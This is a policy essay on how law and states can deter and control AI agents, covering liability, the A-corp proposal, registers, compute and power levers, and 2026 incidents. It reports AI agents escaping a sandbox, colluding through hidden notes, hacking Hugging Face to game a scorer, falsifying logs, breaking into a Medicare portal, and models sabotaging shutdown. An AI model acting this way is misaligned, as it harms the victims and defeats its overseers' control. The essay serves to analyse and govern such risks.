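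Delay may be a greater handicap than any of this. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit may be lost. The inputs come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the companies would race at an assumed speed. The model can therefore suggest how much harm racing might do, but it can't show that real companies would race.

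In a perfectly competitive market, even a tiny alignment tax could ruin a company, but some people think a few large, cautious firms with profit to spare could afford one, as Nike could afford to avoid child labour. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that the further ahead a leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Gan also finds that each company races harder when more companies are competing.

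But a market with few companies can still be fiercely competitive, like the one with three companies in Gan's model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Real companies also have financial obligations. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517bn in the eleven months to August 2026.

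In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from moving faster.

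## What changes when the offender can be copied and acts faster than a court?

Fines and levies deter nobody if the state can't collect them. To collect them, officials have to notice the violation, work out who committed it, decide who is responsible, impose a sanction and stop the offender from doing it again.

Suppose an accountant steals $1m from her employer. An auditor finds the gap six months later, and bank records lead to her account. Prosecutors charge her, a judge sends her to prison, and no accounting firm will hire her afterwards. The case takes two years, but the delay does little harm because at the end of it there is still only one of her and she still wants to stay out of prison. An AI agent could have many copies by then, and it might not care about avoiding punishment.

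### Noticing the violation in time

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, explains why employers already struggle to monitor people. Employers often hire experts to do work they can't do themselves, so they can't easily check it. Some decisions, such as an investment adviser's, can't be judged when they are made. AI agents bring the same problems, and they may also act too fast, too often and too unpredictably for a person to follow.

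A compliance officer who spends two minutes on each decision can review 240 in an eight-hour day. An agent that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so checking all of them would take 360 officers. Checking the decisions of 1,000 copies would take 360,000 officers.

Regulators would check a random sample instead, as tax inspectors do. If 1% of the decisions are illegal, one officer reviewing 240 a day has a 91% chance of finding at least one violation each day. If only one decision in a million is illegal, her daily chance falls to about 0.02%, even though the 1,000 copies together break the law about 86 times a day. Sampling therefore detects habitual offending but usually misses rare violations, which may be the most serious. It also works only if the agent can't tell which decisions she will review.

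Speed is a problem after detection too. An agent that moved stolen money once a minute would move it 1,440 times in a day. If investigators needed a day to trace each transfer, tracing them all would take nearly four years. Courts do not always need to be faster, because banks could hold large payments for a day and stock exchanges can halt trading automatically. But such delays also slow down honest customers, who would object if every transaction were delayed.

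### Which AI did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets his AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a model from OpenAI and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, two FBI agents come to his door because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's, which is a federal crime. A Claude agent appears in the logs, but nobody admits to running it, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

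The FBI first needs what Arbel and colleagues call *thin identity*, a link between an AI's act and the human behind it. In one version of their story, the culprit is a stranger who used another company's model to set a trap that the homeowner's Claude fell into. To find him, investigators would have to follow a chain of agents built on several companies' models, which he would try to break. Starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a passport or setting up a shell company. People who have done nothing wrong may also prefer agents that are hard to trace, because anyone who uses an agent risks being sued over what it does.

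Even a complete chain may not show who is responsible. Kolt notes that under the common law a human agent can normally appoint subagents only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency when nobody can reach the principal. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create further agents to help it. If a shipping company's agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, and the third bribes a customs officer, it is unclear whether the company authorised any of this.

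Knowing who owns an AI may also achieve little when the owner could not have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI agents trained to trade shares developed "pump-and-dump" strategies, pushing up a price before selling, without being asked to. They compare such cases to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Walmart may sometimes have to pay, but it would be very strange if the law could never punish the employee.

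Punishing the AI itself requires *thick identity*, which means picking out an AI that lasts long enough and has steady enough goals for a sanction to change what it does. Arbel and colleagues explain the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for everything Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. Now suppose each twin is equally happy when either gets her way. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes after giving Betty all her savings so that the court can't take them. A court should treat the twins as two people in the first case and as one in the second.

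A court may not know whether two copies of an AI agent are working together. They might cooperate fully, or they might compete because one user wants a flight to Istanbul and another wants one to Copenhagen. An agent that runs for years might also receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains. Researchers can look at a model's weights, but they mostly can't read its goals from them.

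### What does it cost an AI to lose a copy?

Kolt divides the sanctions for a disloyal human agent into three kinds. The principal can end the relationship, the state can impose penalties such as fines or prison, and other people can think less of the offender.

All three work poorly on software. Ending the relationship may be too disruptive, as it would be with the agent that scheduled the ports. AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, so the threat of losing them may not deter an agent. A bad reputation might worry the agent's developer without affecting the agent.

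Developers could try to train agents to value things like money and freedom, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a reason to take its customers' money, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. He adds that AI agents often do harm because they are incompetent. If a customer-service agent misstates the company's refund policy because it has never handled such a case, threatening it won't teach it the policy.

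Copying weakens the sanctions further. Suppose a company runs 1,000 interchangeable copies of an agent that negotiates with suppliers, and one of them pays a bribe. A regulator shuts that copy down. If starting a replacement takes an hour, the company loses one of the 8.76 million hours that its copies work in a year. To keep capacity 10% below normal, the regulator would have to shut down 100 copies every hour. Each replacement also has the same training and instructions as the copy that paid the bribe, so in the same situation it would probably pay one too.

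If the company employed ten human negotiators instead and a court jailed one, the company would lose a tenth of its capacity until it hired a replacement. The jailed negotiator would also have given up a lot to avoid prison, and the other nine would know it could happen to them. Punishing one of 1,000 copies that share the same goals removes at most a thousandth of their means of achieving those goals.

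Copying can also help the regulator. A fault in one copy is probably a fault in all of them, so the regulator could order the company to withdraw them all, as it would recall a car model with bad brakes. A court could not treat human negotiators this way, jailing nine of them for a bribe that a tenth paid. Losing all 1,000 copies would hurt the company badly, so the threat of a recall might persuade it to test them properly before using them. However, a recall would miss any copies that nobody could find.

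There is a little evidence on whether AI systems treat their copies as substitutes for themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite July 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests some models extend their self-interest to copies. But the models may just have reacted to a more dramatic prompt, and o3 is now an old model.

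Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful than Kolt about penalties. They argue that fines can deter an AI that doesn't value money for its own sake, because almost any goal takes computing power, which costs money, so an agent that can foresee a fine will avoid it if paying would leave it less able to pursue its goal. Their online simulation lets sceptics watch language models adjust their behaviour as legal penalties change.

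How much a fine affects an AI agent depends on how long the agent's goal lasts. An agent that only has to win a contract by Friday loses nothing it needs if a court takes its money the following Monday. A fine would have more effect on an agent with plans for the next ten years. So the long-term ambition that makes an unaligned AI dangerous also gives the law some influence over it, at least while it can't escape the fine.

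### The Algorithmic Corporation

For a fine to work, the AI also has to own something a court can take. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose the Algorithmic Corporation (A-corp), a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name.

The owners would have to register publicly. An AI manager would receive a cryptographic key, and the law would treat everything signed with that key as the company's act. The manager could issue weaker keys to other AI systems. One of the homeowner's seventeen copies might be allowed to inspect his network settings, and another to spend up to $100. This would provide thin identity, because investigators could follow the signatures back to the company and its owners.

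Thick identity would emerge less directly. The court would fine the company without trying to count the AI systems inside it, and leave the manager to decide which systems to trust. Giving broad powers to an agent with different goals would put the company's money at risk, so the manager would share the main key only with systems whose goals matched its own. Managers that chose badly would run out of money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with steady goals, which the threat of a fine could deter.

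Bankruptcy is an acceptable way to weed out bad managers when their mistakes are small, but it is a poor safeguard against an AI whose first serious offence might kill thousands of people.

A-corps could also bring back the judgment-proof problem, because Arbel and colleagues would limit owners' liability to what they invested. Suppose an owner splits $1m equally among 100 A-corps. A victim with a $500,000 claim against one of them could collect only $10,000. Arbel and colleagues argue that registration and capital requirements would make it expensive to set up many companies, and that courts could pierce the corporate veil of any with too little capital. If those measures weren't enough, they would accept unlimited liability.

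A harder problem is that the owner may take the profits, leaving the AI with little to lose. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner might let the AI spend some of the company's assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. But this would reward an unaligned AI for good behaviour with the same resources that let it outgrow everyone else in Christiano's example.

Proponents of A-corps reply that a misaligned AI would look for resources anyway, and that it is better for this to happen where the state can see, tax and confiscate them. AI systems that profited from the legal order would also have a reason to defend it against an AI that rebelled. This is a good argument for A-corps while the state is strong, but confiscating the assets of a very rich A-corp requires superior power, which the state may no longer have.

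### Can the owner answer for the agent?

The law has long dealt with agents by punishing whoever they work for. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can usually sue the driver's employer, which lawyers call *vicarious liability*. Holding owners liable for their AI agents could make the agents behave without anyone having to punish software, because an agent that tries to do what its owner wants will try to keep the owner out of court.

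*Law-Following AI 4*, a 2022 blog post by Cullen O'Keefe, argues against relying on the owner's liability to make an AI agent obey the law. A capable agent may find that hiding a violation serves its owner better than obeying the law. Legal scholars disagree about which harms by AI agents would make the owner liable at all. An AI without liability of its own would also face fewer constraints than a human employee.

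Cullen considers his fourth reason decisive. An agent must be able to judge whether an action is illegal before it can work out whether its owner might have to pay, so it would be simpler to make the agent obey the law than to have it estimate the owner's expected fine. Hiding an illegal act can reduce that fine, but the act is still illegal.

In the earlier discussion of deterrence, a $60m penalty with a 20% chance of detection was enough to deter a chemical company from a violation worth $10m. If the company's AI agent can hide the evidence well enough to halve that chance, the expected penalty falls from $12m to $6m, and an agent perfectly loyal to the company would break the rule. The penalty would have to exceed $100m to deter the company again.

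A defender of vicarious liability can answer that this is a reason to improve detection. An agent aligned with its owner already has a reason to obey the law if the owner will probably have to pay for its violations. Police could use AI to find evidence hidden by an agent. And since some owners would choose unscrupulous agents, somebody would have to enforce the law against owners anyway.

This answer seems right for aligned agents whose owners can pay, so most of the law could continue much as before if engineers solved the alignment problem. Cullen's worry about evasion would then be about whether investigators can keep up with agents that hide evidence. Owners may also prefer not to know what their agents are doing, but courts could hold them liable whether they knew or not.

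Making the owner liable doesn't deter an agent that is unaligned with its owner. An agent diverting money to its own ends has no reason to mind if the owner later goes bankrupt. But liability can still persuade the owner not to use the agent. Suppose an agent would earn a company $2m a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing $500m of damage. The expected damage is $5m a year, so a company that would have to pay for all the damage should leave the agent switched off.

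But a company with only $100m can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1m and it would use the agent. A much richer company would also use it if it wrongly believed the chance of disaster was 0.1%, because it would expect to lose only $500,000. An unaligned agent would have a reason to encourage that mistake. Compulsory insurance would help deter the poorer company, since full cover would cost about $5m a year at a fair price, but it wouldn't correct the richer company's mistake if the insurer made the same one.

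Sometimes there is nobody to sue. Arbel and colleagues point out that the person behind an agent may be dead, penniless, abroad or impossible to find. Such cases are more likely with *open-weight models*, whose parameters are public. Anyone with enough hardware can copy and run one, and its developer may have no record of who is using it. In these cases, the state has to stop the agent directly or cut off the resources it needs.

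### Keeping a banned system out of the market

Copying with permission is already routine. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct up to 100 subagents on a single task, according to its developer. These run on the user's account, and the user can stop them. An AI that copied itself without permission would be much harder to stop. Arbel and colleagues cite Anthropic experiments in which a model tried to copy itself to protect its goals from further training. But to survive outside a laboratory, the copy would also need hardware, money to pay for it and a way to escape notice, and these experiments are not evidence that a model could manage all of that.

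Arbel and colleagues compare a model's stored weights to DNA in a test tube, because the weights can do nothing until somebody runs them. In a world of A-corps, an escaped copy would have no company of its own and would be "effectively unbanked", and firms that rent out computing power would prefer customers they could sue.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes using buyers and sellers in a similar way. In 2023, she first proposed a national register of the most advanced models, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. A model wouldn't have to pass any test, but its developer would tell the government in confidence how much data and computing power it had used, how it had tested the model and what dangers it knew of.

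Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, just as employers do for failing to check that a new employee is allowed to work. Hadfield calls registration a possible "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not looked for, the government could suspend the models concerned. If buyers' software checked the register each time it used a model, suspending the negotiating agent would cut off all 1,000 copies from their lawful customers almost at once. China already registers algorithms and chatbots, according to Hadfield.

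Agents would need a separate, public register. Hadfield borrows a test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1m on a retail website within a few months. To pass, the agent might have to order stock, rent a warehouse and hire people. A supplier it failed to pay would need to know whom to sue, and the register could name a responsible person or business. If legislators later allowed agents to own property and be sued themselves, Hadfield says the agents would also need assets or insurance. An agent that broke the law could lose its registration, and with it most of its economic value.

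Arbel and colleagues doubt that people would check AI agents' credentials voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer prefers not to know who his partners are. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to show their credentials and businesses to verify them. A business that didn't check might share liability for any harm.

Such a system could protect aligned AI without catching every offender. In the earlier example, a rival makes goods for $90 while an honest company spends $100. If the rival is unregistered, it has to buy computing power from sellers who ignore the register, and they will charge extra for the risk. If computing power accounts for $45 of the $90, a markup of 25% would raise the rival's costs to just over $101 and wipe out its advantage. But the markup would barely reduce the profit of an agent that spent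 $45 on computing power to steal $1,000, and an agent that ran on stolen hardware wouldn't pay it.

Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the register before running a downloaded open-weight model for internal work. If the business skipped the check, there would be no outside buyer to notice.

The government also can't learn an agent's goals from its registration. An unaligned agent with a solvent owner, satisfied customers and no known violations would look the same on the register as an aligned one, and officials would have no reason to suspend it until they caught it doing something wrong.

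## What happened when AI agents broke rules in 2026?

Officials got some practice in 2026 at dealing with AI agents that had already done something wrong. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do either. The attack on Hugging Face became public before the Medicare break-in did.

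### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could hack. The agents worked in a sealed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

Two months earlier, in May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time a team at the company noticed both the notes and the forbidden connections. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the store offline, responders discovered that someone had gained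 administrator's rights over it. OpenAI shut the store down, restricted what agents could do with it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

The next day, the agents found another way to leave notes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the new message board. Two of these researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. By 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

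OpenAI had accidentally made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. After one agent found a way in on 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they were inclined to help their "peers". In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several groups of its servers. They also copied private data, including four private code repositories.

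Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach's summary of the company's forensic timeline. It still didn't know whose agents they were. On 16 July it announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were taking control of the company's own systems. Investigators found login details for Hugging Face among the files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they warned Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face had already changed two of them because of the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two incidents were probably connected, and announced this publicly on 21 July.

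By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all known work using this family of research models and secured their weights. Six days later it found another version it had overlooked on its own computers, and shut that down too. Shutting agents down did not remove the keys and code they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model had used keys and code from the earlier attack to regain administrator rights over the software store.

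Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The Medicare portal

In November, the Australian government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Then it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved public and non-public data without the agency noticing.

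OpenAI didn't notice the break-in either until it went back over billions of past training and test runs. Its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company told Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after the email.

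OpenAI's agent had found this flaw 83 days before the email, and an attacker could have done a lot in that time. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between someone detecting a security flaw and attackers using it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

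Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the break-in on 24 September, Australian time. He told reporters he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and promised that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the agent. OpenAI replied that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company published an apology on 29 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised at a parliamentary committee hearing, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (6 October).

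### How much could anyone find out without OpenAI?

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems without knowing who was behind it, but OpenAI worked out whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face already had the server name and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI, especially with help from law enforcement. In the Medicare case, the government had nothing to investigate until OpenAI's email arrived. If OpenAI had deleted its records instead of searching them, that break-in might have stayed secret.

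Independent investigators also depended on OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, spent a total of six days on its premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine the agents' behaviour in May or the company's handling of the incident, so the main evidence about the warnings OpenAI missed is its own account. That account is embarrassing enough to be fairly credible, but a company could admit some mistakes and leave out worse ones.

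METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether the agents deceived people and whether particular training runs made them misbehave. The Decoder reported that METR expects a full investigation to need deep access to the company and to take weeks or months, which makes six days short by comparison.

Some of the agents also worked on ways to falsify their own logs, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. The agents whose reasoning they read were trying to fool the scoring program rather than human investigators, but an agent could use the same methods to hide a crime from the police.

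A conspiracy of 700 people would almost certainly have leaked, but OpenAI discovered the attack through a monitoring tool that had picked up agents doing something else. The agents were copies of only two models, so many of them were likely to make the same choice. A developer might therefore have hundreds of informers or none, depending on whether it had trained such models to report wrongdoing.

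Punishing individual agents would probably have achieved little, because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An agent might deliberately crash the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. "Recruiter" agents looked for others that had little of their budget left and urged them to volunteer. This looks like Arbel and colleagues' example of the twin who gladly takes the blame for her sister. But many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they expected the scorer to disqualify them for having already seen the answer. Their behavior is weak evidence that an agent with more to lose would do the same.

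### What did governments do?

The state could easily find someone to question because OpenAI has executives, offices and customers. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both appeared before the Australian committee, where they acknowledged that they were free to decide whether to report a break-in by one of their agents. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report such break-ins, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

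The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A source told Axios that the agency planned to take testimony from top executives. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, also under consumer-protection law.

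A subpoena is a strong tool against a company because a court can punish a refusal to comply. But consumer-protection law addresses a hacking attack only indirectly. The FTC's interest in marketing suggests that a case might depend on whether the companies misled customers about safety. The agency could win such a case without anyone deciding who is responsible for a break-in that no human ordered.

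Albanese said in September that the Australian inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. By November there had been no prosecution. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The victim was a government agency, which could presumably have made a report. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly, so it is unclear whether Australia lacked a suitable law or the will to use one.

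On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, though it didn't publish the review. It promised an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The review recommended that officials consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a time limit. It also recommended developing options for a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the offence would apply when a company develops a model that causes harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". None of this was yet a legal duty, but the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

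When a human employee breaks into a computer, prosecutors can usually point to someone who meant to do it, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant its agent to enter the Medicare portal. Burke said that no company should be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded". The new failure-to-prevent offence would let a court consider whether the company had been careful, instead of looking for criminal intent in the software.

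Judging by OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, a jury in such a trial might reasonably decide either way. A prosecutor would point out that staff let a test continue after the alarm on 27 June, and that the company restarted its hacking tests two days after it discovered that someone else controlled the software store. OpenAI could reply that it had blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and that the agents then exploited one that nobody had known about.

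But OpenAI volunteered much of this evidence. If candid reports led to convictions, other companies would write less candid ones or stay silent. Suppose a company finds that its agent broke into a system and that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost $20m in penalties and lost business, and there is a 10% chance that outsiders will find out anyway. A company that cares only about money will report the break-in only if the penalty for hiding it exceeds $200m. If the law spares companies that report promptly, cutting the cost of reporting to $5m, the penalty only has to exceed $50m. With the same $5m cost but a 1% chance of discovery, it would have to exceed $500m.

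The review recommended exploring legal protections for companies that disclose incidents. These would help, but detection matters just as much, because reporting laws work best when the state can find some of the break-ins itself. Services Australia had missed the agent for 83 days, so a company in OpenAI's position could have thought exposure very unlikely.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argued that AI companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. This is nearly the opposite of the judgment-proof problem, since a very rich company can pay a large fine and a legislature can always set a larger one. But Walsh is right that the threat of prison may deter an executive more than a fine deters her company. That threat would do more to prevent accidents than to stop an agent that is already acting.

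### An agent without a cooperating owner

OpenAI stopped the agents itself. It owned the computers they ran on, could read many of their messages and wanted them to stop once it knew what they were doing. The police didn't have to find or switch off any servers. The incidents are therefore good evidence that governments can question a large AI company, but not that they can stop an AI that no company controls.

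Hugging Face had to defend itself without help from the agents' owner, and it cut off 700 agents within about two days of the break-in. But activity was already falling before it did so. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, and the remaining agents had found little to help them fool the scorer. Hugging Face's defences might have had more trouble with agents that kept running and had a reason to stay.

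The agents had no such reason, since most were trying to pass a test that would soon be over. The unaligned AI in Christiano's example, by contrast, gathers resources and reinvests them. OpenAI was paying for the agents' computers, but an AI without an owner would have to pay for its own. It would also have far more reason than OpenAI's agents to hide from people.

Hiding might not be very difficult. OpenAI's agents used login details that other people had accidentally exposed, and sent some of their traffic through a program that belonged to another company's customer. Police who followed that trail could have questioned people who had nothing to do with the attack, like the homeowner in Arbel and colleagues' story. In July the trail also contained the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI was willing to explain it. A person running a downloaded model on rented computers might keep no logs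 and might not admit anything to the police.

The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only those that a victim noticed or a company chose to disclose. Engadget lists more from October, when Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites and one of them sent a false murder tip to law enforcement in Philadelphia. All of these agents had well-known owners, but that may be because such agents are easier to catch. If an agent with no owner had broken into a Medicare portal, no security team would have searched its old records, and nobody would have emailed Services Australia.

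## Which levers do states keep, and could dependence on AI weaken them?

An AI agent with no owner still needs a computer, electricity to run it and usually some way of paying for both. The computer is in some country, and that country's government can send people to unplug it. States may therefore have more power over AI than the Medicare break-in suggests, because they can shut off the equipment without understanding the agent or knowing who started it.

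### Chips, electricity and payments

The largest AI computers are almost impossible to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch, a research institute with no legal powers, finds such sites from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and it can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and a government could get more accurate figures from the electricity company.

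Most of these computers are also in very few countries. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Their governments could therefore physically reach about nine-tenths of it. They can also influence who gets new chips. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Such controls can slow the growth of an AI that needs more hardware, but they don't affect chips that a buyer already has.

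The concentration may not last. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670bn on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. But it called the American lead fragile, because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are holding back construction in America while China tries to catch up. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the figures for May 2025 are already old.

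States can also use payments to stop an AI agent that rents servers. A court can order a bank to freeze the agent's account, and the police then don't need to find the machine, because the company that owns it will switch the agent off when the rent stops.

Cryptocurrency makes AI agents harder to regulate. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch 2025) describes agents that run on blockchain networks and manage their own money and computing power, and argues that states lose the ability to regulate them as they become more independent. But a blockchain runs on somebody's computers, and a company that rents out servers for cryptocurrency usually needs ordinary money to pay for electricity. States can regulate the exchanges where the company gets that money. This would affect many companies that rent to unknown agents, though an agent that steals computing power doesn't need to rent servers.

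### What did the Texas pause achieve?

In 2026 Texas tested how much a state can get from AI companies by controlling their electricity. The state's utility regulator had asked 377 data centre firms how much water and power they used, and only 28 answered, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that wanted to join the grid and said officials must refuse to connect any project that failed it.

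The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, acted the same day. It stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines that use 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. More than 1,800 projects were waiting in its queue. KETR's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) reported that they had asked for a total of over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand.

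This time ERCOT had replies from 93% of 465 projects by 5 November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, and from 95% by early December. The response rate for the first survey, which companies could ignore without consequence, was 7%. That survey counted firms rather than projects, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the pause is the obvious explanation for the rise. ERCOT didn't need to threaten police action because a data centre is worth little without electricity.

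Companies had to answer questions about each project's ownership and "controlling interests" as well as its water and power, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). A court that wanted to hold somebody responsible for an AI agent might start with the ownership information.

The 474 gigawatts overstate the pause's power, because refusing electricity to a data centre that nobody was going to build doesn't hurt anyone. The head of the utility regulator said in June that much of the demand would never arrive. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it left 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, out of its first planning study.

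The pause also didn't cover data centres with their own power plants or those outside ERCOT's area, such as in El Paso. Most companies that answered ERCOT didn't want their answers made public. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that only six projects had agreed to publication.

Texas showed that a state can get answers from companies that want something from it, but data centres that were already running stayed on, and nobody tried to disconnect a working AI system. A standard contract that the regulator's staff proposed in November would go a little further by letting ERCOT audit large customers and, in specified circumstances, give their share of the transmission network to someone else.

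### Fines, recalls and promises

Legislators have given some regulators direct powers over AI developers. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

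For any company with a turnover above €500m, 3% is the higher figure. Suppose such a company could save 1% of its turnover by skipping a safety requirement. Even if the Commission always imposed the maximum fine, skipping the requirement would save it money on average unless the chance of detection was more than one in three. At the other extreme, a start-up with €2m in the bank can't pay a €15m fine.

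The power to withdraw a model may deter a large company more than the fine. If a company earns a fifth of its turnover from selling one model in Europe, losing those sales for two months costs it 3.3% of a year's turnover. If the company refused to pay a fine, the Commission could still tell European businesses to stop buying the model, which wouldn't require collecting any money from the company.

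American states have concentrated on finding out what developers are doing. California and New York require them to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks, and Illinois has an audit law. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) explains that an auditor can check whether a company's safety plan is good enough and whether the company follows it. Without an auditor, the public has to take the company's word for both.

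The White House Accord also provides for audits, but it is voluntary. If an Illinois developer turned its auditor away, the state could take it to court. A company that did the same under the Accord would have broken a promise to the president. That might embarrass it, and a regulator might argue that it had deceived its customers. But Winter and Bullock think trusting every company to follow a voluntary standard when many billions of dollars are at stake would be "a recipe for disaster". They add that a group of companies has no legal authority to make a defector comply, however good its standards are.

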